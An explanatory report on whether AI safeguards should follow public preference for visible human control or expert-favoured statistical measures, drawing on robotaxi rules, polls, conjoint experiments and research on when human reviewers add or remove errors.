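# Should AI safety mechanisms follow public preference when experts judge them less effective?

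## What exactly is in conflict?

A safety mechanism for an AI system is any rule, device, procedure or person meant to make harm from that system less likely or less severe. Some mechanisms are easy to see, such as a doctor who signs off a computer's diagnosis or a driver who can grab the wheel. Others are less visible, such as an automated check on a chatbot's answers or a yearly audit of accident records. People often want the mechanisms they can see, and most of all a human in charge. Specialists sometimes conclude that a less visible mechanism would prevent more harm. Arguments about what to do then tend to mix up the questions of what people want, what works, and who has the right to choose.

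A city that allows driverless taxis faces a simple version of this choice. It can require a person in every car, or it can set a maximum crash rate, make operators report every crash, audit the reports, and withdraw the permit of any company that exceeds the limit.

Sencer-Mura, Lee and colleagues' *H. F. No. 4216* (2026), a bill in the Minnesota House of Representatives, would require self-driving vehicles to have a "human safety operator", a licensed person in the driver's seat who can at all times monitor the vehicle and intervene, for instance by taking manual control or shutting it off. The bill stalled in committee, as KAXE reported in *Self-driving car regulations stall in Minnesota House committee* (2026). Boston councillors had proposed a similar rule the previous autumn, according to Bloomberg Government's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025). Such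 rules are examples of visible human control, meaning a safeguard that people can see and understand because a person decides, watches or can step in. Human oversight is a broader term for any arrangement in which a person reviews, approves or can override what an automated system does, even if that person works in a distant office and passengers never see them.

The audited crash rate is a statistical safeguard, meaning that its worth shows only in outcomes measured over many cases, not in a single trip. Britain has partly moved towards such a safeguard. Section 2 of its Automated Vehicles Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), calls for principles under which authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and the responsible minister must also assess the fleet's performance every year. But the draft principles in the government's June 2026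 consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), concern how a car behaves before it gets its permit, such as whether it anticipates hazards and obeys traffic rules. Ministers expect good behaviour to make roads safer. A pure crash-rate standard is therefore somewhat simplified, but it is useful for seeing what is at stake.

### Three meanings of "less effective"

Suppose an expert tells the city that monitors are less effective than audits. The expert might mean that monitors prevent fewer injuries per trip or per dollar. The expert might also mean that the city will end up with more injuries once people react to the rule by riding or staying away.

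Medical researchers make similar distinctions. *Paris MEM*, the protocol for a trial of trauma treatment after the 2015–16 terrorist attacks in France, separates efficacy (whether a treatment works under ideal circumstances) from effectiveness (whether it works in ordinary practice) and efficiency (how much time and money it takes). *Efficacy, effectiveness, and behavior change trials in exercise research* describes the contrast between efficacy and effectiveness in a way that also applies well to safety rules. A programme may work for the people who follow it and still do little for the people who are offered it. The difference depends largely on uptake, the share of people who use a system or comply with a measure.

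In a hypothetical city, residents take 10 million trips a year, each by driverless taxi or in their own car. Their own cars cause 10 serious injuries per million trips. Driverless taxis cause 6 with no safeguard, 3 with a monitor on board, and 4 with an audited standard. The monitor costs $10 a trip and the audit $1.

| | Monitor in every car | Audited crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries prevented per million driverless trips | 3 | 2 |
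| Cost per injury prevented | $3.3 million | $0.5 million |
| Injuries a year across the city, if high fares keep people away | 72 | 64 |
| Injuries a year across the city, if an empty driver's seat keeps people away | 58 | 76 |

The monitor prevents more injuries per trip, but the audit prevents more per dollar. The safeguards are the same in the third and fourth rows, but the citywide totals differ because riders respond differently. In the third row, the monitor's wages push up the fare, so people take only 4 million driverless taxi trips, compared with 6 million under the audit. In the fourth row, they take 6 million trips with the monitor and 4 million under the audit, because they will pay extra for a human and avoid a car without one. All the figures are made up, and a real monitor could prevent fewer injuries per trip than an audit, or none.

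The word "effectiveness" is best reserved for how much a safeguard reduces expected harm once people's responses to it are counted, which is what the last two rows measure. It is the hardest of the three quantities to know in advance, because estimating it requires forecasting behaviour as well as testing the device.

American regulators ran into this problem over child seats on aeroplanes. Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003), in *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children*, studied a proposal to make every child under two travel in a safety seat rather than on a parent's lap. They assumed, from car crashes and earlier aviation data, that an unrestrained child is 2.5 times as likely as a restrained one to die in a survivable crash. But such crashes are so rare that the rule would prevent only about 0.4 deaths a year nationwide, and other plausible inputs gave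 estimates from 0.05 to 1.6. If the extra seat cost a family $200 per round trip, each death prevented would cost about $1.3 billion.

That sum leaves out the families who would decide to drive, which is more dangerous than flying except over short distances. By the same calculations, the rule would cause more deaths than it prevented if more than roughly 5 to 10% of families switched to driving.

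In August 2005, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) declined to require separate seats for children under 2 because it expected the added fares to lead more families to drive, causing more highway deaths, as AviationPros' *FAA Decides Children Under 2 Won't Need Plane Tickets* (2005) reported. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, had pushed for the rule along with the American Academy of Pediatrics. The board thought the forecasts of families switching to driving were too high, and its own research, according to CBS News, found no correlation between higher air fares and more highway deaths. The FAA's own analysis found that a seat would protect the child in it, but the experts disagreed about how parents would respond to the rule.

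### Four things called "public preference"

Public preference, the other side of the conflict, is no easier to define. When someone claims that the public wants a human in the car, the evidence may be a poll, a considered judgement, a vote, or how people spend their own money.

A poll records a stated preference, what people say they would choose. The person who answers pays no fare and may never have seen a crash figure. Facts can move the answer. The British transport department commissioned six public workshops on its "careful and competent" benchmark, and participants were more accepting of it once they understood that it sets a higher bar than the average driver meets. A choice made after learning the facts may thus differ from a poll answer even when the question stays the same. It does not follow that informed people start to think like statisticians. The same participants, according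 to *Automated vehicles*, still tended to describe good driving by how a driver behaves rather than by how often drivers crash. (Consultation results are something else again. An earlier British consultation on a similar benchmark found 56% in favour and 39% against, but those were the people and organisations that chose to reply.)

A vote or a law has a standing that polls lack, but it may still be hard to read as a preference about safety. In Minneapolis, the city council passed rules that would have required human monitors in robotaxis, the mayor vetoed them, and an attempt to override the veto fell two votes short (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*, 2026). The council and the mayor disagreed even though both answer to the city's voters. Supporters of the rules also wanted to protect thousands of rideshare jobs, so a vote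 for the monitors was not only about crashes.

People show their preferences as users by whether they get into the cab, buy the extra plane seat, or eat the food that worries them. These choices are harder to dismiss as idle talk because people risk their own money and safety on them. But the choices also reflect price, habit and what is available, and they leave out pedestrians and cyclists, who face the risk without buying anything. Officials may also have to decide before there is any user behaviour to observe. Waymo, the robotaxi company, had not begun to carry customers in Minneapolis when the council voted.

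One person can hold all four preferences at once. Someone might tell a pollster that every robotaxi needs a monitor, change their mind after seeing the crash record, vote to require monitors anyway because a cousin drives for a living, and then ride home in a robotaxi without one because it is cheaper.

### Legitimacy and trust

Even if the public's preference and the ranking of safeguards were both clear, they would not settle who gets to decide. That depends partly on legitimacy, which here means that those bound by a decision have reason to accept it, whether or not they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) contrasts this normative sense with the sociologist Max Weber's descriptive one, in which a regime is legitimate when its people believe in it. A survey can measure legitimacy in Weber's sense, but it cannot settle whether a decision is justified,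 because people may go along with an authority that has no right to rule them.

Here, trust means people's willingness to rely on a system or institution. Most philosophers think trust involves more than reliance, since a broken alarm clock disappoints its owner but does not betray them. But willingness to rely is what matters to a regulator, because it determines whether people get into a car. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* treats trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property of the person or thing to be trusted, so either can exist without the other, as when people trust a dangerous car or avoid a safe one.

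Legitimacy and trust can also exist without each other. An elected council could hold open hearings, publish the crash data and adopt an audited standard by a lawful vote, and most residents might still refuse to ride. The decision would be legitimate even though residents didn't trust the cars. A company could also put cars on the street without the permit the law requires and keep its crash records secret. Its riders might be happy with the low fares and trust the service completely, but it would lack legitimacy because the pedestrians crossing in front of its cars never had a say.

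Research on the European Union provides a rough classification of the sources of democratic legitimacy. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, takes two sources from the political scientist Fritz Scharpf. Input legitimacy comes from citizens voting and making demands, and from representatives responding to them. Output legitimacy comes from policies that solve the problems they address. Schmidt adds throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the process in between, including whether officials are accountable, information is open and outside groups get a hearing. In the robotaxi case, a monitor rule that a majority of the public demanded would have a good claim to input legitimacy, while an audited standard that prevented more injuries would have the better claim to output legitimacy. The throughput legitimacy of either would depend on how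 fairly it was made.

*Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt and Wood, 2019) explains that scholars often assume participation and results can make up for each other. On this view, good results may excuse a lack of participation, and bad results may matter little if citizens approved the policy. Fair procedure, by contrast, cannot make up for poor results or missing participation, though a bad procedure can cast doubt on both. If that is right, better hearings alone will not settle a dispute between a popular safeguard and one that prevents more harm.

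### Two simple answers

In *The Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2001) describes two camps. Technocrats think that regulators should follow the evidence and that officials should educate the public where it has its facts wrong. Populists distrust experts and think that a democratic government should respond to what citizens actually fear. Public fears and expert judgments can differ widely. In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the public's ranking of environmental health risks with its own experts' ranking. The public put radioactive waste and hazardous waste sites among its top five worries, but the experts rated neither risk high. Indoor radon, which the experts did rate high, came near the bottom of the public's list.

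The two answers have also conflicted in international law. *Risk Regulation, Endogenous Public Concerns, and the Hormones Dispute* (Chang, 2004) examines the European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. European officials defended the ban by citing consumer anxiety, and the United States replied that anxiety without a real risk to health could not justify it. The World Trade Organization ruled against the ban under an agreement that requires members to base such rules on scientific risk assessments. Europe kept the ban, and the United States imposed tariffs in response. Sunstein leans towards the technocrats, but in a later article that Chang quotes, he calls both positions "far too simple".

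Supporters of each answer do not always state the premises it rests on. The case for following the experts holds only if they have measured the right thing, which is harm after people have responded and not just harm per trip. Their ranking also has to be free of their own interests and blind spots, and the public has to disagree because it has the facts wrong, rather than because it cares about something the experts left out, such as having a person to hold responsible. The moral premise is that a safety rule exists to reduce harm, and that a mistaken belief about risk gives nobody a claim to have the rule written their way. Even then, someone has to decide what counts as harm, and Chang points out that a mistaken fear still makes the person who feels it worse off.

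The case for following the public depends on there being a public preference to follow. Either polls, informed choices, votes and behaviour must point the same way, or there must be some reason to put one of them above the rest. The preference must also be the public's own, and Chang warns that interest groups may stir up fears that benefit them. How much harm the popular safeguard lets through matters too, except to someone who thinks the public has a right to choose however much harm results. The moral premise is that people who live with a risk may choose the safeguard that protects them less, and that a majority may choose it for everybody, including a cyclist who would rather have the lower crash rate than the monitor.

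## How much performance will people give up to have a human in control?

Most Americans say they want people to stay in charge of AI. In a September survey of 2,140 US adults, reported in AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), about eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. Democrats and Republicans agreed at similar rates. A week earlier, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards and 9% opposed it.

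An independent standard is close to a statistical safeguard, which people usually contrast with human control. Large majorities seem to want both, and neither pollster made respondents choose between them. Respondents can call human control very important without giving anything up, and they can say the same of protecting workers and promoting innovation, which AP-NORC also asked about. To learn whether people would accept more crashes or more missed tumours in return for human control, a pollster has to include that trade-off in the question.

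### Questions with a price

Quinnipiac's question did include a trade-off between safety and speed, since it asked about safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". But someone willing to wait longer for safer AI might still refuse to accept more injuries in order to keep a human at the controls.

Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, surveyed 2,036 people about several other trade-offs in January and February 2026. According to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*, respondents first rated twenty principles for a good future with AI, then saw principles paired with a drawback, and finally chose between competing principles. Support for some safeguards hardly changed when the drawback fell on companies. In Fathom's *AI Governance*, 86% backed verification even if it slows innovation, and 87% backed accountability even if it exposes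 companies to liability.

Other trade-offs reduced support much more. Support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% when it would require the United States to cede control. About 90% of respondents said it was important to verify that AI products for children are safe before anyone uses them, but the public was split when the alternative was a faster launch with continued monitoring, according to Fathom.

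However, none of the trade-offs Fathom asked about involved a loss of safety. The poll question closest to the dispute between experts and the public comes from an earlier Quinnipiac University poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026). It asked 1,397 adults to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% would rely on a human alone, and 81% wanted both.

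Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took this as a sign of how little people trust AI. He may be right, but only the 14% clearly turned down the more accurate option. The question compared an AI with a human and gave no accuracy for the two together, so a respondent could reasonably assume that a second reader catches what the first one misses and choose "both" to get the best performance. Cancer patients answer in much the same way. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care*, a 2025 review, covers nine studies that asked about the choice, and most patients wanted a physician who uses AI. Some were willing to trust AI alone, particularly when it was more accurate.

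### How a conjoint experiment works

In a conjoint experiment, researchers describe two versions of a system in a short table, set each feature at random, and ask respondents which version they would rather have. The version with a human in control may also make more mistakes, so respondents have to weigh one feature against another instead of rating them all very important.

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) used this method to study software that screens job applications. In one comparison, System A lets an AI decide alone, doesn't explain its decisions, and wrongly rejects about 10% of qualified applicants. In System B, the AI only makes suggestions and a human decides. System B explains its decisions but wrongly rejects about 30% of qualified applicants.

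One answer to one such question shows very little, since a person might pick System B for the explanation. Over thousands of randomly built pairs, though, the other features even out. Systems with a human are no more likely than systems without one to offer explanations or to have a low error rate. The researchers can then simply compare how often people choose each kind. Applicants chose systems in which the AI decided alone 32% of the time, and systems in which it made suggestions to a human 60% of the time. The gap of about 28 percentage points is the effect of the human, averaged over all the combinations of other features that the applicants saw. (Researchers call it an average marginal component effect.)

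The method also doesn't require people to report how much weight they give each feature of an option, which they often can't do accurately when asked directly. It still measures stated preferences, because no one in the experiment actually applies for a job.

### Who decides on a job application

Wang and colleagues recruited 1,919 US job seekers through the online panel Prolific. Three quarters said an AI had evaluated them before. Each participant made eight choices between systems that differed in who made the decision, the share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and which of four other features they offered: an explanation, the option to have a human evaluate the application from the start, an appeal to a human after a rejection, and an independent audit for bias.

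Human involvement made applicants 27.2 percentage points more likely to choose a system, a larger effect than that of an appeal (15.6 points), an opt-out (12.9), an explanation (12.8) or an audit (6.8). Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% added 28.5 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from the effect of human involvement.

The experiment was also designed to test why applicants care about procedure. If they want an appeal only because it can reverse mistakes, they should value it more in a system that wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants than in one that wrongly rejects 10%. If they want it for some other reason, such as being treated with respect, its value to them need not depend on the error rate.

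Failing to find a difference would not have settled this, because noisy data can hide one. So before looking at the data, the researchers publicly committed to treating a change of less than 5 percentage points across the whole range of error rates as negligible. To pass, all plausible values of the change had to lie within that margin. The appeal passed easily, with its estimated value rising by 0.1 points between the lowest and highest error rates. The opt-out (0.5 points) and the audit (1.2 points) also passed.

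There is no sign that applicants want a human involved more when the system makes more mistakes. Human involvement's advantage over an AI deciding alone was 28.5 points when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, 28.9 points at 20%, and 23.9 points at 30%. If anything, applicants cared slightly less about having a human at the highest error rate, the opposite of what we would expect if they wanted one to correct errors. That decline was not statistically significant in a second standard model, and Wang and colleagues do not conclude that people value human involvement less as errors rise.

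A smaller comparison supports the same conclusion. Applicants slightly preferred having a human decide after seeing AI suggestions to having a human see only the applications that passed an AI screen. Only the first arrangement lets the human accept someone the AI would reject. If applicants preferred it for that reason, their preference should have grown with the error rate, but it stayed the same.

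These results count against the idea that applicants want procedure only as a way to fix errors, but they don't show what else applicants want from it. Nothing in the descriptions indicated how well an appeal works, so applicants might have doubted that an employer with a very inaccurate screening system would run a good appeal. Or they might have taken the offer of an appeal as a hint that the true error rate was lower than the one shown.

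### Why the effects are not exchange rates

A human and a 20-point cut in wrongful rejections have about the same effect. But Wang and colleagues warn that their effects do not measure how much of one thing applicants would trade for another, so we can't conclude that applicants would accept 20 more wrongful rejections per hundred qualified applicants in return for a human.

If half of all applicants looked only at who decides and the other half looked only at the error rate, a conjoint experiment would find large and similar average effects for both features. Yet no applicant would trade one for the other, because the first half would accept any number of errors to get a human and the second half would accept no extra errors. The average also combines how many people hold a preference with how strongly they hold it, so it can point the opposite way from the majority's preference.

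The size of an effect also depends on the range tested. The wrongful rejection rates here, 10% and 30%, are far apart. If they had been 1% and 3%, accuracy would probably have changed far fewer applicants' choices, and having a human in control would have looked much more important by comparison.

### Where performance counts for more

One might expect patients to want a human even more than job applicants do. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) asked 3,000 US adults to imagine visiting a clinic with a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. A booth photographs the rash and an AI gives an initial diagnosis. Respondents chose one visit from each of six pairs, and all the visits cost the same.

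The presence of a clinician made participants 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit. Compared with an AI that performs worse than a general practitioner, one that performs as well as a general practitioner added 19.1 points, one as good as a specialist added 24.8, and one better than a specialist added 32.5. In the University of Michigan's press account of the study, *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*, co-author Nicholson Price says that performance mattered more to participants than a human in the loop.

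That conclusion depends on the starting point. All three performance figures are measured against an AI that is worse than a general practitioner, which few clinics would want to use. Patients in this experiment cared most about avoiding a bad AI. If the AI is already as good as a general practitioner, making it better than a specialist adds only 13.4 points (32.5 minus 19.1), which is less than a clinician adds.

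*Preferences for Artificial Intelligence Clinicians Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, an older study comparing groups surveyed in 2017 and 2020, also found that people want both accuracy and human involvement. Accuracy carried about 40% of the total weight in people's choice of diagnosis, more than any other feature, but both groups preferred a joint diagnosis by an AI and a clinician to one by either alone.

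The clearest evidence that performance can matter far more than human involvement comes from Britain. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, surveyed 2,143 people in December 2019 about systems that decide on work visas and parking permits. The table below compares their results with those from the two American experiments, showing effects on people's choices in percentage points.

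| Experiment | Change in human control | Effect | Change in performance | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, hiring | A human decides, not the AI alone | 27 | Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 29 |
| Bracic and colleagues, skin rash | A clinician is present | 18 | AI goes from worse than a general practitioner to better than a specialist | 33 |
| Horvath and colleagues, work visas | Human share of the decision rises from none to 75% | 4 | Accuracy rises from 80% to 99% | 18 |
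| Horvath and colleagues, parking permits, little official discretion | Same | 3 | Same | 15 |
| Horvath and colleagues, parking permits, wide official discretion | Same | 1 | Same | 11 |

The wording may explain part of the difference between hiring and permits. In the British experiment, the researchers varied how much of the decision the human made, but every system had an administrator who processed the application, even when the algorithm made 100% of the decision. Wang and colleagues varied who had the final say. People may care a lot about whether a human decides at all but very little about whether the human's share is 25% or 75%.

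The stakes also differed, since a rejected job applicant loses a chance of work, while a British respondent choosing a visa system was judging how the state should treat somebody else. Respondents did not always want more human judgement. Where officials had wide discretion over parking permits, support was highest when humans made only a quarter of the decision.

The British and American results agree on two points. A permit system lost 9 to 12 points when the right to appeal was removed, far more than it gained from any change in the human share, so British respondents also valued a procedure they could use. Human involvement did little to make up for an inaccurate algorithm, just as the job seekers' preference for a human was no stronger when errors were common.

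### What counts as a small gain

German respondents gave up other safeguards for better performance in two studies with more than 3,000 people, reported in *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement* (König, Felfeli and colleagues, 2022). The studies covered algorithms that predict burglaries or skin cancer, and respondents chose between two algorithms or no algorithm. The algorithms differed in cost, how much say stakeholders had in the design, who could inspect how they worked, and the share of actual burglaries or cancers they detected.

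People valued transparency as much as about 4 percentage points of detection when the algorithms performed poorly (5% to 15%) and more than 6 points when they performed well (85% to 95%). König and colleagues conclude that people readily give up transparency for small gains in effectiveness.

Whether these improvements are "small" is debatable. An algorithm that predicts 5 of every 100 burglaries nearly doubles its performance if it improves by 4 points. One that detects 85 of every 100 skin cancers misses 9 instead of 15 if it improves by 6 points. If people would give up such improvements for some transparency, they value transparency quite highly. The experiment can be read as supporting both sides, since respondents would accept some missed cancers for a safeguard they liked, but only up to a point.

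König and colleagues' results bear on audits. Respondents gave no more credit for thorough testing by independent experts than for letting the police or other users see how the algorithm generally works, although experts would regard these as very different safeguards. The study did not test human control, so its results bear only indirectly on a monitor in a robotaxi or a doctor beside a scanner.

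A related paper, *Algorithms in the public sector* (Wenzelburger, König and colleagues), found that performance affected acceptance much less than did trust in the organisation using the algorithm and the personal importance of the problem. The two results are compatible, since a person may prefer the more effective of two police algorithms but object to both because they don't trust the police. So an experiment that compares versions of a system can miss objections to the system itself.

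According to Wang and colleagues, two earlier studies also found mixed preferences. In 2022, Nussberger and colleagues found that at every level of accuracy tested, people valued being able to interpret an AI's decisions, though they rated this as less important when accuracy was higher. In 2024, Bansak and Paulson found that people often prefer human decision-makers to algorithms, but that the preference can depend on performance and context. Unlike the respondents in these two studies, the job seekers were choosing a system that would judge them, which may be one reason they cared so much about who decides.

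### Safety as a goal and safety as a result

In the largest recent experiment, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) studied what people think regulation should aim for. They surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents compared proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or technology firms, and worked either nationally or internationally.

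People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first. That was about four times the gap on either of the other two questions. Respondents in every country leaned towards safety, though in China the difference was not statistically significant. The preference was stronger among those who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them personally. It was weaker among people with high levels of education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs.

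This is informative about what people want regulation to achieve, but it does not test which safeguard achieves it. A proposal could put safety first by requiring a human monitor or an audited crash rate, and respondents saw neither. Someone who prefers safety to innovation can agree with an expert who wants the audit because it prevents more injuries. If that person still demands the monitor, they may expect it to be safer.

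### Do people really prefer weaker safeguards?

No experiment here told people that one safeguard prevents more harm than another and then asked which the law should require. The hiring experiment comes closest, because some applicants had to choose between a human with many wrongful rejections and an AI with few. On average, having a human decide and having fewer wrongful rejections mattered about equally. This supports a limited version of the premise, that many people will give up some performance to have a human decide about them. Performance still strongly influenced choices in every conjoint experiment that varied it.

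There is better evidence that people prefer a visible human to an audit or a certificate. In the hiring experiment, a human had four times the effect of a bias audit. In the medical experiment, a clinician had an effect of 18.4 points, compared with 11.1 each for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration and certification by the Mayo Clinic, a prestigious hospital group, and 7.8 for certification by a local hospital.

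These comparisons may still be unfair to statistical safeguards. Respondents learned only that an audit or certificate existed, and saw the system's performance on a separate line. A good audit is supposed to improve performance, which respondents valued highly, so they may care a good deal about what audits are meant to achieve even if they care little about audits themselves.

Outside experiments, patients rarely learn how accurate a medical AI is, as Bracic and colleagues point out, and citizens seldom see accuracy figures for a permit system. They can usually see whether a person is present, so real choices may favour human control more than the experiments suggest.

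People who choose a human in a survey may change their minds if they have to pay extra for one. Human reviewers have to be paid, but the job seekers could add one at no charge, and every medical visit had the same price. When Horvath and colleagues included a cost, raising the price of a parking permit application from £10 to £100 reduced support by 18 points, many times more than human involvement increased it.

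People's behavior may also be a poor guide to what they accept. Wang and colleagues asked applicants whether employers have the right to use AI to make decisions, and whether they would apply to employers that do. On a five-point scale, the average was 2.85 for the first question and 3.24 for the second. About 8% of respondents doubted that employers have the right but intended to apply anyway. An employer who took applications as a sign of support would be wrong about these people, and so would a pollster who took their doubts to mean they wouldn't apply.

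Finally, the experiments did not tell respondents how good the human is. The job seekers read that a human decides, but not how much time that person has for each application or whether they ever disagree with the AI. The patients read that a clinician is present, but not whether the clinician can tell when the AI is wrong. Many respondents probably imagined someone careful and competent, but an actual reviewer may not be careful or competent.

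## When does adding a human make a system less safe?

A human reviewer can correct a system's mistakes but can also overrule correct outputs. Which happens more often depends on the reviewer and on how often the system is wrong.

### The break-even point

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer corrects 30% of the mistakes and wrongly overrules 1% of the correct decisions. That removes 30 mistakes and adds 9, so the error rate falls from 10% to 7.9%. Engineers then improve the system until it gets only 20 decisions in 1,000 wrong. The same reviewer now removes 6 mistakes and adds about 10, so the error rate rises from 2% to 2.38%. The reviewer is as accurate as before but has fewer mistakes to correct and more correct decisions to wrongly overrule.

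More generally, let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrules. After review, the error rate is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term covers the errors that remain and the second covers the new ones. Review helps only if it removes more errors than it adds, so *ec* must be larger than (1 − *e*)*f*. Rearranging gives

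*e* > *f* / (*c* + *f*)

With *c* at 30% and *f* at 1%, the threshold is 0.01 divided by 0.31, or about 3.2%. This reviewer improves any system that errs more often than that and harms any system that errs less often.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but they often aren't. A monitor who stops a taxi for no reason usually does less harm than one who lets it hit a cyclist. If a wrongful override does a tenth as much harm as an uncorrected error, the threshold drops from 3.2% to about 0.3%. A person who can only stop a system is therefore easier to justify than one who can replace its decisions, as long as stopping is safe.

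### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, lowers *c*. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes between failing to act because the machine gave no alert and acting on wrong advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that comes close to measuring *c* directly. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. So the very experienced group caught a little under half of the errors, and the inexperienced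 group caught a fifth. However, the researchers had planted the errors, and a real product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably lose its users' trust.

Professionals outside medicine also follow bad advice. EU Policy Lab (2025) reports an experiment in which human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They followed an AI as readily when nobody had designed it to be fair as when somebody had. In Catalonia, staff who use a tool called RisCanvi to predict which prisoners will reoffend agree with it 96.8% of the time, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, even though only 18% of its positive predictions are correct. (A high rate of agreement is not always a bad sign. Someone who reviews an excellent system should rarely disagree with it.)

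People also defer more when an output is hard to check, as *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes. Making outputs easier to check may not make people's judgments more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested ways of showing people the actions of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks in many steps. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed.

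*c* tends to fall as the system gets better. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants searched images for targets while a mock AI drew boxes around likely ones. When the boxes were more accurate, participants did better overall but accepted more of the wrong boxes. In the example above, if a better system makes the reviewer less watchful and *c* falls from 30% to 10%, the threshold rises from 3.2% to 9.1%. The threshold then rises as the system's error rate falls, so the reviewer becomes harmful sooner than the simple calculation suggests.

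Even attentive people tend to miss things that rarely appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the effect is hard to reduce and occurs in trained radiologists and airport baggage screeners as well as laboratory volunteers. Someone monitoring a system that fails once in 10,000 cases is looking for this kind of rare event.

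People supervise less well after long stretches of watching. In 2018, a self-driving car hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in the United States. According to an article in The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, long enough for its operator to become complacent and stop supervising it. The car alerted the operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. Nobody can take over a car that quickly, so an operator who relies on such an alert has a *c* of practically zero.

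### Why reviewers overrule correct outputs

Reviewers who pay close attention can still do harm. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* explains that people responsible for a decision want to contribute to it and tend to underestimate how accurate AI systems are. Both tendencies raise *f*.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, also found that people underuse AI advice, but for a different reason. They paid participants to judge whether statements were true or false, and showed them the AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. When the AI was confident, participants would have been right more often if they had followed it. Participants gave the AI's estimate about the right weight but were too sure of their own judgement. If other reviewers are similarly overconfident, telling them how accurate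 the AI is won't prevent many bad overrides. Showing them how often they are wrong themselves may be more useful.

Stress and time pressure can have the same effect. In 1988, the combat system on the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner. The crew rejected the identification under extreme stress and shot the plane down, as Kahn and colleagues recount.

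Trying to counter automation bias by telling reviewers to be more suspicious can backfire. Researchers often treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person has to pick out the signs of a problem from everything else, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies this idea to AI oversight. A more suspicious person raises more alarms, both true and false, so *c* and *f* rise together. The table compares the reviewer from the example with an imaginary sceptic who corrects 60% of errors but wrongly overrules 5% of correct outputs.

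| System's error rate | After the original reviewer (*c* = 30%, *f* = 1%) | After the sceptic (*c* = 60%, *f* = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.8% | 12.0% |
| 10% | 7.9% | 8.5% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 6.8% |
| 2% | 2.4% | 5.7% |
| 0.5% | 1.3% | 5.2% |

The sceptic is the better choice for a system that is wrong 20% of the time, but raises the error rate of a system that is wrong 5% of the time. As the system's own error rate approaches zero, the error rate after review approaches *f*, so the reviewer causes almost all the remaining errors.

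To improve, reviewers have to get better at telling good outputs from bad ones, not just become more or less willing to object. Training may help. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, a target identification task with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public who had done the same task. The academy's training may not be the reason, since cadets differ from the public in other ways.

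### A reviewer with nothing to add

In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 people, most of them students at the technical university ETH Zurich, predicted how American high school students had ranked on a maths test. They saw nine facts about each high school student, such as family background and favourite subject. Before each block of five students, they chose whether to get estimates from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers told participants that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and had picked human estimates almost identical to the model's. Participants could earn up to 15 Swiss francs for an accurate prediction.

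The 108 participants who had to submit the estimate they received chose the algorithm over the equally accurate human 66% of the time. The share was 7 percentage points higher among the 184 who could change the estimate before submitting it. These results don't necessarily contradict the hiring experiment, because the job seekers there were choosing who would judge them, while these participants were choosing help with a guess about a stranger.

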